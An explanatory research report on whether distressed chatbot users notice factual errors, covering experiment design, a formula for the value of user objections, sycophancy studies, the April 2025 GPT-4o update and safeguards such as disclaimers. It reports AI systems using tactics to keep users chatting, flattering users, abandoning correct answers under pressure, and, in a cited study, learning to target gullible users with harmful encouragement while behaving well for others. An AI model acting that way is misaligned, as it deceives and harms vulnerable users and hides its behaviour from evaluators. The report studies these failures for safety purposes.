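Users need different skills to notice manipulation and factual error. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" contains no false statement, so medical knowledge would not help a user object to it. She has to recognise it as an attempt to keep her in the chat. A calm reply that puts the fever threshold at 39°C applies no pressure, but the number is wrong. A nurse would reject that number at once but might still be persuaded to stay in the chat, while a person who is quick to sense flattery could accept the number without question.

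The two can overlap. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the chatbot that had the list of tactics included made-up information in 3.9% of its replies about financial decisions and 1.9% of those about emotional ones. Those replies came close to the situation that matters for error detection, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone noticed that the information was made up.

The number of people who noticed a hidden aim is therefore not an estimate of how many would notice a wrong fact. Recognising a wrong fact depends mostly on what a person already knows, which these experiments didn't vary.

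The findings about speaking up carry over better, because contradicting a friendly chatbot is about as awkward when it has misinformed the user as when it has pressured her. If people stay polite to a chatbot that begs them not to leave, some will probably stay polite to one that gets a number wrong. Their politeness would raise the criterion for objecting in the chat without lowering sensitivity to errors. Forgiveness like Sabrina's would have the same effect on reports to the company.

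## Designing an experiment that tests the question directly

No published experiment appears to have counted the language-model errors users catch after being put into different emotional states, or compared those counts between people seeking support and other users. A few come close, and a better design would fill their gaps.

Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, tried to make people happy, interested, angry, sad or afraid before they used an automated aid for X-ray screening. This worked for some of the emotions, but they had no significant relationship with how much people trusted the aid or relied on it. This is another reason to expect small effects. But a person can rely on an aid as much as before and still get worse at choosing when to rely on it, which a measure of overall reliance would not detect.

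Lammert (2025), in *Human Factors in XAI*, reports several experiments on computer advice about lotteries. The best lottery depends partly on how much risk a person likes, so researchers can't count how many errors participants caught. In one experiment, every participant underwent a procedure meant to make them angry, and they followed the advice more when it came with certain explanations. The experiment had no calm group for comparison, so it can't show how anger affected them. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) induced happiness or fear before people used a decision aid, but measured how well they remembered and understood its explanations.

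Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) report the most suggestive result in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They showed people 1,000 short arguments containing logical fallacies, 800 of which language models had reworded to sound more emotional. Readers named the fallacy, or chose "none", and said which emotion they felt most strongly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.283 with fear, 0.337 with sadness, 0.437 with no emotion and 0.528 with enjoyment. The difference between fear and no emotion was statistically significant, while the difference between sadness and no emotion narrowly missed significance.

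This finding could mean that fear makes people miss errors, or that missing errors makes people afraid, since someone who doesn't see the flaw in an argument about a danger has more reason to fear the danger. Every argument contained a fallacy, so we also can't tell how often frightened readers would have objected to a sound one.

### Choosing the distress

Researchers can recruit people who are already upset or induce distress during the experiment. Natural distress is stronger and lasts longer. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot on people after a breakup and followed up seven days later, so recruiting them is feasible. But people who have just had a breakup may be younger, sleep worse and use chatbots more than a calm comparison group. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the main experiment should induce the emotion. A smaller study could then check whether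 naturally distressed people show the same pattern.

Researchers often use film clips to induce emotion. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) pooled 45 studies of such clips. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) tested an eight-minute online procedure that combines film with music. But a film about strangers can only produce incidental emotion.

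A better option is to recruit people who share a real worry and randomly choose which of them think about it. Suppose every participant fears losing their job in the next round of layoffs. Half spend eight minutes writing about what might happen to them, and half write about their commute. Finding enough people shouldn't be hard. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, had 1,208 people recall an event at work that had angered them, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 for a study in which people discussed a real dispute with a chatbot. The experiment should stick to anxiety, because anger may have the opposite effect on objections.

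The experiment can test both incidental and integral emotion in the same participants. Before the writing task, everyone reads a short staff handbook from an invented company, which the researchers then take away. Participants later ask a chatbot about the handbook's rules as if they worked there. Half the questions are about layoffs, such as notice and severance pay, and half are about travel expenses. An anxious participant's fear is integral to the layoff questions and incidental to the travel questions.

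The handbook stands in for the leaflet that the parent half remembers. Participants have all seen the right answers in it, so a missed error is less likely to come from ignorance. But they won't care much about severance pay at a fictional company. A small payment for each correct answer would help a little.

The experiment has to vary support-seeking separately from emotional state. Half of each group would first ask the chatbot for support, and the other half would go straight to the handbook questions. Calm participants can't ask for support about layoffs without becoming anxious, so they could ask for encouragement with something mild, such as exercising more. Assigning people to these conversations tests the effect of receiving support, which may differ from the effect of choosing to seek it. Researchers should therefore ask everyone beforehand which kind of conversation they would prefer.

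### Planting the errors

Each participant asks twelve questions and gets six wrong answers, three on each topic. A computer randomly picks which answers are wrong, as in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, so every question gets a right answer for some participants and a wrong one for others.

The errors should range from obvious to subtle. If the handbook promises four weeks' notice, an obvious error would be four days and a moderate one three weeks. A subtle error would keep the four weeks but count them from the layoff meeting instead of the date of the letter. Each topic would include one error of each kind. Researchers would adjust the errors in a pilot study until calm people caught about 60% of them.

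An assistant that gets half its answers wrong may make all participants more watchful than usual, so the experiment can compare anxious and calm people but can't estimate how many errors either group would catch at home.

The chatbot's replies must be the same for everyone. *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) found that ChatGPT's output changed with the emotion people were asked to express while working with it. A live model could therefore give anxious participants different errors or a gentler tone. When a participant objects, a scripted reply should thank her without correcting or defending the answer. If the chatbot admitted its mistakes, people who spoke up early would learn to distrust the remaining answers.

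### Recording what people notice

The chat log shows only the objections a participant raises openly, so a separate form after the last answer is needed to capture errors she noticed but didn't mention. For each question, she writes down what she now believes the rule is, marks the chatbot's answer right or wrong, and says how sure she is. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) asked evaluators whether they had noticed "any incorrect content, flaws or gaps" and, if so, to describe the problem. The form should also ask for this description, because it shows whether the participant found the planted error or imagined a different one.

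Participants' anxiety may fade before they reach the form, so the conversation should take less than ten minutes, with a pause halfway for them to reread what they wrote. *Contributions of emotional state and attention to the processing of syntactic agreement*, an experiment on reading sentences with grammatical errors, checked people's mood after each of four film clips and found that the intended mood held every time.

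Asking participants about anxiety to check that the induction worked can give away the purpose of the study. In the 7,000-person study *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, a separate group rated the film clips without doing the main task. Here, a separate group could do the writing and rate their feelings immediately, while the main participants answer mood questions at the end, mixed in with unrelated questions. Measuring heart rate might also help. In one of Lammert's experiments, a smartwatch recorded a larger change in heart rate in anxious people than in happy ones, while software that reads facial expressions detected no difference.

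The calm group also needs checking, because even neutral memories shifted negative feelings by 0.43 standard deviations in the meta-analysis *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*. Adding a small group that writes nothing would show whether writing about the journey to work is neutral.

The next day, when the anxiety has passed, everyone judges the same twelve answers again. If participants who had been anxious reject wrong answers that they accepted the day before, they probably knew the rule and failed to use it. The calm group's second judgments show how much people change their minds without having been anxious.

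### Working out the sample size

Suppose calm people catch 60% of the errors and anxious people catch 50%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive, which correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula. If each person sees one wrong answer:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

Six wrong answers per person give more information, but not six times more, because a careful person tends to catch most of them and a trusting one tends to miss most. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 (a person's answers are no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (all of her answers are the same). With a correlation of 0.3:

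Design effect = 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5

Wrong answers needed per group = 385 × 2.5 ≈ 963

People per group = 963 / 6 ≈ 160

The correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption. The differences between participants that Yazan and colleagues found in agreement with wrong answers imply a correlation of roughly 0.35, which would raise the number from 160 to 177. Adding more errors helps little, since twelve per person would only reduce the 160 to 138.

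A group of 160 is enough to detect a fall in hits but not a fall in sensitivity, because sensitivity also depends on false alarms, which add uncertainty. The table shows the group sizes needed for other aims, assuming six right and six wrong answers per participant and a correlation of 0.3.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Hits fall from 60% to 50% | 160 |
| Hits fall from 60% to 55% | 640 |
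| d' falls from 1.09 to 0.84 (hits fall from 60% to 50%, false alarms stay at 20%) | 370 |

(The last figure assumes that hits and false alarms vary independently between people. If those who reject more wrong answers also reject more right ones, fewer people are enough.)

A sensible target would be about 370 anxious and 370 calm participants after exclusions. Yazan and colleagues excluded 32 of their 231 participants, and at that rate researchers would need to recruit about 860 people. Even with that many, the study could reliably detect whether support changes the effect of anxiety on hits only if the change were at least about 13 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point change would take about 1,280 people after exclusions.

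### Signs of a bad result

If the anxious group isn't clearly more anxious than the calm one, finding no difference in errors caught isn't evidence about the effect of anxiety. Leon and colleagues had this problem when their recall task failed to produce anger or gratitude. Analysing only the people who did become anxious could bias the comparison, because they may differ from the others in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

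A pilot study should remove questions with errors that nearly everyone catches or nearly everyone misses, because they cannot show whether anxiety affects detection. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, for example, very few participants found the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong about the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic right. Real facts can also change, which an invented handbook avoids. The same quiz asked which country has the most forest per person, and the right answer changed from Suriname to Guyana after the experiment ended.

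Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* reduced this risk in two ways. It described the study broadly as one about emotional experiences with an AI assistant, and it included a separate task done without AI and scored by people who didn't know each participant's condition. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. If participants report strong anxiety but their heart rate doesn't change, that would be a warning sign that they are answering as they think they should.

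Differences in age and AI literacy could be mistaken for an effect of distress. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and that older people tended to know less about chatbots. Random assignment should balance both, unless anxious people drop out more often. The risk is greater in the companion study of natural distress, which has no random assignment. Researchers should measure age, AI literacy and knowledge of the handbook before the conversation. Peters and Scharlau similarly had everyone classify the images without AI in an earlier session.

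The final warning sign is a report that gives the share of errors caught but no false-alarm rates.

### Protecting participants

Giving false information to anxious people needs a strong justification and tight limits. The invented handbook removes most of the danger, because no one will rely on its notice period. Giving a false fever threshold would be unacceptable, because a frightened parent might remember 39°C long after forgetting the correction. Researchers therefore can't ethically run the version of the experiment that matters most.

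Participants can't give fully informed consent if telling them about the planted errors would spoil the test. They can still agree to take part after being told that the writing may upset them, that the chatbot can make mistakes, that the researchers will hold back some details until the end, and that they can stop at any time without losing their pay. Haduong and Smith went further and gave people two practice questions with feedback, partly to show that the AI could be wrong. This is more open, but it probably makes people more careful than they would be with an ordinary chatbot.

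Every planted error needs a correction. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) told participants after each item whether the chatbot had been right and what the correct answer was. Doing that here would reveal the test, so the corrections have to wait until after the second look. A day's delay is acceptable if the errors are about an invented company. If they are about real facts, the second look and the corrections should come in the same session, after a calming break. Distracted participants may learn little from a correction, so researchers should follow up with a short quiz and repeat any correction that a participant gets wrong. They should also message the corrections to anyone who quits early.

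People in crisis should not take part. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, 54.0% reported that an AI had done at least one harmful thing, such as normalising a harmful behaviour or discouraging them from talking to others. Such reports were more common among people with active suicidal thoughts (correlation 0.31), self-injury (0.29) or greater distress (0.21). The correlations are modest and don't show that chatbots made anyone worse, but they are reason enough not to expose this group to deliberate errors. Screening should come before random assignment and exclude anyone with current suicidal thoughts, recent self-harm or a recent psychiatric hospital stay. Everyone else should have a person to contact if the writing upsets them more than expected.

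Researchers would then learn little about the most distressed users from the experiment, but they can learn something from errors that nobody planted. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), people who had lived with depression tried a chatbot and discussed its answers. One spotted a wrong suicide statistic and suspected that ChatGPT had confused attempts with deaths, while another thought the chatbot seemed accurate. Interviews like these can't measure a hit rate, but they show that some people in this group catch serious errors.

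### Which result would support which expectation

The private form gives the main test of whether distress weakens or sharpens error detection.

| Anxious people compared with calm people | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reject fewer wrong answers, and at least as many right ones | Distress weakens detection |
| Reject more wrong answers, and no more right ones | Distress sharpens detection |
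| Reject fewer of both, with similar d' | Distress makes people slower to judge any answer wrong |
| Reject more of both, with similar d' | Distress makes people suspicious of everything |
| Judge equally well on the form but object less in the chat | Distressed people notice errors and keep quiet |

The two topics help explain why. If worry uses up attention, anxious people should do worse on both travel expenses and layoffs. If fear makes them check what they are afraid of, they should do better on layoffs and no better on expenses. Both could happen at once, so averaging across the topics could hide both effects.

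If anxious and calm people caught the same share of errors in a study with 370 people per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points either way. That result would rule out a ten-point drop in the share of errors caught, for this kind of anxiety and this kind of question, but not a drop of two or three points.

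## Calculating what user objections contribute to oversight

An exact count of the errors distressed users catch isn't enough to measure how much protection their objections give. An objection repairs a wrong answer only if the chatbot then corrects itself. A mistaken objection can also do harm. For example, a parent who wrongly remembers 39°C from a leaflet may persuade the chatbot to abandon a correct answer of 38°C.

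A simple formula combines the two effects:

Net benefit per answer = e·h·r − (1 − e)·f·g

- e is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong.
- h is the share of wrong answers that users notice and dispute.
- r is the chance that the chatbot then corrects itself.
- f is the share of right answers that users dispute.
- g is the chance that the chatbot then abandons a right answer.

The first part is the share of answers that objections change from wrong to right, and the second is the share they change from right to wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

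| Users | e | h | r | f | g | Repaired | Spoiled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.018 | +0.014 |
| Distressed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.048 | −0.016 |

In every 1,000 answers, the calm users' objections lead the chatbot to correct 32 wrong answers and abandon 18 right ones, a net gain of 14 right answers. The distressed users' objections also lead it to correct 32, because these users receive twice as many wrong answers but dispute half as large a share of them. But their objections also lead it to abandon 48 right answers, a net loss of 16, so the chatbot would be more accurate if it ignored those objections.

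Objections are more useful when the AI's error rate is higher, because there are more errors to correct. If the error rate for distressed users were also 0.10, their objections would cause a net loss of 38 correct answers per 1,000 instead of 16. The net benefit of objections is therefore a poor guide to how safe users are. After objections, calm users end up with correct answers 91.4% of the time and distressed users 78.4%.

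Rearranging the formula shows that objections help only if h/f is greater than the break-even ratio, (1 − e)·g / (e·r). For the calm users this ratio is 2.25, and they dispute wrong answers four times as often as right ones. For the distressed users it is 1.5, but the calculation makes the harsh assumption that they dispute right and wrong answers equally often, so their objections don't distinguish between the two at all (a d' of zero).

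The formula also leaves out errors that users notice and deal with alone. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) accepted poor replies and fixed them by hand because "it's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting".

### Which inputs researchers have measured

No study appears to have measured any of the five inputs separately for distressed and calm users in real conversations. The only comparisons for e come from artificial tests, in which sadness raised errors mainly in some models trained to be warm. The evidence on the other four comes from users in general or from scripted objections.

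The nearest figure for h comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the user did, and the remaining 9% were mixed. This suggests an h of perhaps 0.12 to 0.21, but "failure" covers much more than factual errors, including replies that addressed a different goal from the user's. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. Among longer conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign in 50%.

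*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to measuring h and f together. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and used a language model to judge whether the chatbot was right.

| What the chatbot did | Users disputed it when it was right | Users disputed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 19.3% | 23.8% |
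| Endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users disputed the chatbot's wrong positions only 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as its right ones. Their objections depended more on whether the chatbot agreed with them than on whether it was correct. They disputed it more often when it correctly challenged their view than when it wrongly endorsed it, so a chatbot that endorsed users' views when it was wrong and challenged them when it was right would get more objections to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

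These percentages cover only users who replied, in conversations that Huang selected because the chatbot took a clear stance. They also depend on which model judges the chatbot's challenges. When a different model judged a sample, users had disputed 14% of the right challenges and 27% of the wrong ones, a noticeably better ratio.

Researchers have measured r and g more often, because they can script the objections. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for the case where the user disputes every answer, so h and f are both 1. Small models answered multiple-choice questions and then read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection barely changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy when the model had room for only a short reply. With room for a full reply, the model corrected far more of its mistakes, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

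Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, ran a similar test on eight models. In the smallest, doubt was about five times as likely to turn a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. In the largest, correction was somewhat more likely. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that responded to "wrong" by changing its answer, whatever the answer was.

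The last column of the next table applies the break-even rule to these results, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong. For their objections to help, users must dispute wrong answers more often than right ones by the factor in that column.

| Model and condition | Source | r | g | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, user appeals to authority | *Correction or Manipulation?* | 56% | 5% | 0.8 |
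| GPT-6 Luna Pro, user persists | *Correction or Manipulation?* | 83% | 21% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, full reply | Lee | 43% | 14% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Aamir and Bin Adil | 23% | 15% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, short reply | Lee | 12% | 8% | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Aamir and Bin Adil | 33% | 32% | 8.6 |
| Chemistry model, worst version | *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* | 6% | 32% | 45 |

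If users were only as discriminating as those in WildChat, their objections would lower accuracy in every row except the first. The break-even ratio also rises as models improve. If one answer in twenty is wrong instead of one in ten, each figure roughly doubles, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that an objection could overturn.

This probably understates how much users who know the answer contribute, since most of these objections gave no reason. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT told a student that an average was 11, the student asked "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT immediately corrected itself.

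The wording of an objection matters even for the largest models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them on moral judgments. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the comment. A mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. Across models, how often a model yielded to opinions was almost unrelated to how often it yielded to challenges. A company that measures r or g with "Are you sure?" may therefore learn little about how its model responds to a parent who writes that she remembers 38°C.

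Developers would like to lower g without lowering r. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer, it also stopped correcting nearly all its wrong ones. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false objections least often but also accepted valid corrections least often. Grok 4.6 gave in almost as rarely and accepted substantially more valid corrections, so the trade-off is avoidable.

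The table of invented cases assumes that g rises from 0.20 to 0.30 when the user is distressed, but the evidence for that is mixed. Aamir and Bin Adil compared objections that expressed distress or disappointment with plain ones. Llama-3.1-8B changed a correct answer on 45 questions only after the emotional objection and on 19 only after the plain one. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 15 and 49 questions respectively.

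In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra ended up endorsing the premise in 65 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 97, including a few that the models got wrong from the start. Emotional appeals were the tactic most strongly linked to a model weakening its position. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already giving way.

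### When errors and misses rise together

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are distressed and everyone asks the same number of questions. The chatbot gets 10% of calm users' questions wrong and 20% of distressed users' questions. Calm users miss 40% of the errors they receive, and distressed users miss 70%.

| Users | Share of users | Error rate | Miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
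| Calm | 90% | 10% | 40% | 4% of their answers |
| Distressed | 10% | 20% | 70% | 14% of their answers |
| All | 100% | 11% | 43% | 5.0% of all answers |

A company that knew only the averages would multiply 11% by 43% and get 4.7%. The difference is the covariance between errors and misses, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

Undetected errors = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

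0.0500 = 0.11 × 0.43 + 0.0027

With two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in error rates and the difference in miss rates, here 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3. This adds about a quarter of a percentage point, so the overall estimate is nearly right. But distressed users' actual rate of undetected errors is 14%, about three times the estimate. They receive 10% of the answers but 28% of the undetected errors.

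A company could easily make this mistake by taking its error rate from a standard test and its miss rate from a study of ordinary volunteers. It would get the right total if it measured misses on the errors its own users received, because distressed users receive a larger share of those errors. The average miss rate would then be 45%, and 45% of 11% is 5.0%, but this total would still not show the 14%.

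*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar calculation for workplace hazards. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, 6% get past both, provided their misses are unrelated. If the AI also missed every hazard that the person missed, 20% would get past both. Distress could cause such overlap, but obscure questions probably cause more of it because they are hard for both the model and the user.

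### Ratings as a reward

Training on user ratings can make the overlap worse. Suppose users press thumbs-down whenever they would dispute an answer and thumbs-up otherwise. In the first invented example, calm users approve of 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so their ratings favour accuracy. Distressed users approve of 80% of both, so they would rate a wrong answer higher than the right one if it were slightly more soothing.

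The company might not notice, because if a tenth of its users were distressed, the combined ratings would show 89% approval for right answers and 64% for wrong ones. In a small check of real conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found two cases where a user chose the answer with the most mistakes and one where a user dismissed correct replies about vaccine safety as propaganda.

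Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some simulated users, described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In terms of the formula, training had concentrated the bad answers among the users least likely to object. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no substantial increase.

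The users were artificial, and their descriptions probably made them easier to identify than a real distressed person. Companies also use other rewards that should counteract this, as Anthropic did with the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Giving user ratings more weight can contribute to sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

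OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In both accounts, specialists had doubts about a model that the test users preferred.

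The reversal was quick:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, it decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
- **Monday, April 28:** It started returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

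User feedback may well have caused much of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. It is still unclear how much the ratings contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a test of the same update without them. The company wrote only that feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

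But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users also complained right away about unearned flattery. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Within days, complaints like these and OpenAI's own monitoring had exposed the fault, which the tests before release had failed to do.

Both arguments are right, because they concern different kinds of feedback. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one reply, while a complaint with an example describes a fault that other people can check. Complaints are the better safeguard, but they come from people who recognise the fault and dislike it. About 10% of the discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy. In March 2025, a month before the update, people wrote to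 OpenAI's leaders to praise ChatGPT for understanding them as no person ever had. Some of them may have been more affected than those who complained in April.

The complaints also fixed less than the quick reversal suggests, because OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which CEO Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic.

### One user's correction and many users' reports

When the student corrected the average, only that student got a better answer. When enough users report a fault, the company can fix it for everyone, including people who never noticed. This second kind of detection works even if most users miss the fault, as long as a few report it.

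Suppose a fault affects a million people and one in 10,000 reports it. The company gets 100 reports. If it normally receives 1,000 complaints a day, and that number typically varies by about 30 either way by chance, 100 more will stand out. Now suppose the fault appears only when users are distressed, 100,000 of the million are distressed, and they report it half as often. The company gets five reports, which it can't distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

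Anthropic had this difficulty in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. The company's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes that made the tool worse for different groups of users at different times. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to tell them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It reversed the first change after 34 days and fixed the second after 15. Anthropic says the fixes were possible because users sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples.

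Programmers are unusually good at catching AI errors because they can run the code and see it fail, while a frightened parent has no similar way to test a fever threshold. Potts and Sudhof found that failures with an overt complaint were most strongly associated with software development.

If a user reports nothing, her conversation is also harder to investigate. In an earlier case, Anthropic said its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users have not reported as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025).

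## Choosing safeguards for users who may not object

A company that can't count on users to object needs another way to protect the parent who types "thank you" and goes back to bed. The options differ in how much work they leave to her. A warning leaves her to do all the checking, a prompt or a second source helps her check, and a better model requires no extra work from her. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but mostly on people with no particular reason to be upset, so we can only infer how well the results apply to distressed users.

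### Warnings and general distrust

A disclaimer works, if at all, by making users suspicious enough to check. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 adults to judge 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The chatbot's answers differed in accuracy, in how confident they were meant to sound and in whether they carried a disclaimer. The researchers, not a clinician, judged ten of the answers right and five wrong.

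On average, 58% of participants rejected a wrong answer as inaccurate and 14% rejected a right one. If neutral responses count as acceptance, d' is about 1.3 and c about 0.45. More participants (71%) rejected the wrong answer about the feverish child, but 30% also rejected one of the two right answers about the same problem. Some of the errors were crude ("Heartburn is never dangerous"), so people would probably catch fewer subtle errors, such as a threshold one degree too high.

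The study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were right, compared with four of the eight without one, so the answers that most needed a second opinion mostly had no disclaimer. After the only wrong answer with a disclaimer, 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, but nearly the same share said so after a wrong answer about a rash that had no disclaimer. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The study recorded only what participants said they would do and didn't measure how they felt.

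Peters and Scharlau ran a better-controlled test, in which they randomly assigned 131 participants to receive either neutral instructions or instructions to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. Participants then sorted geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real, with advice from a simulated AI. The sceptical group rejected 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% in the neutral group. Right advice also improved the sceptical group's performance slightly less than the neutral group's. The researchers did not vary or measure emotional state in this study either.

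Partway through, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, then to 60% and 45%. Participants' reported trust did not clearly fall until accuracy dropped below 75%, and once the advice improved, they used it as much as before. A company therefore shouldn't expect users to notice when a new model is a little worse than the old one.

A disclaimer's placement may affect how well it works. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer before the conversation didn't change people's attitudes to the chatbot's output, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance. The closest test to an emotional conversation is probably a study of real disputes, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

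A more basic weakness of the usual wording, "This is not medical advice", is that it is compatible with a threshold of 38°C, 39°C or 45°C, so it gives the parent no reason to doubt the one the chatbot gave her. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings specific to the symptom, though they did not test them. A fixed notice saying that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs medical help now would contradict the chatbot's error. A simple rule could add this notice to every answer about infant fever, whatever the model wrote. The rule would fail if the software didn't recognise the topic, and the parent might still believe the more reassuring message.

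### Prompts that force reflection

Some designs make users do a short exercise before they can accept an AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such exercises in an experiment with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group was asked to identify the plan's assumptions. Another was asked to pick the plan's most critical step and consider what would happen if that step changed or failed. A third group was given both exercises, and a fourth was given neither.

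People given the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work least often, and those given the what-if prompt did so most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. The paper's summary that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

The paper reports that, after adjustment for individual differences, the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of an accurate judgment compared with no prompt, which is the opposite of the raw pattern. This may be a coding error, because the adjusted results exactly reverse the raw order of all four groups. They also make faulty drafts easier to judge than sound ones, although the raw results show that faulty drafts were harder. If the researchers coded the outcome backwards, the adjusted analysis would favour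 the assumptions prompt. Until they clear this up, the study is weak evidence for or against the prompt.

In an interview study in the same paper, the assumptions prompt helped one participant, who had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, realise that the AI was relying on information nobody had given it. Another participant said the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which making people consider why an AI might be wrong reduced their overreliance but frustrated them.

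These participants were paid and had an hour to spend. A frightened parent has less patience and less spare attention, and she can leave. If 1,000 frightened people ask a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong, and they miss half of the errors without a prompt, 50 people believe a wrong answer. If a prompt cuts the share of missed errors to 40% but makes 10% of people give up before they reach the answer, 36 people believe a wrong answer. That is 14 fewer, but 90 people who would have received a right answer get none. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on what those people do next, since calling a doctor would be fine but waiting until morning might not be.

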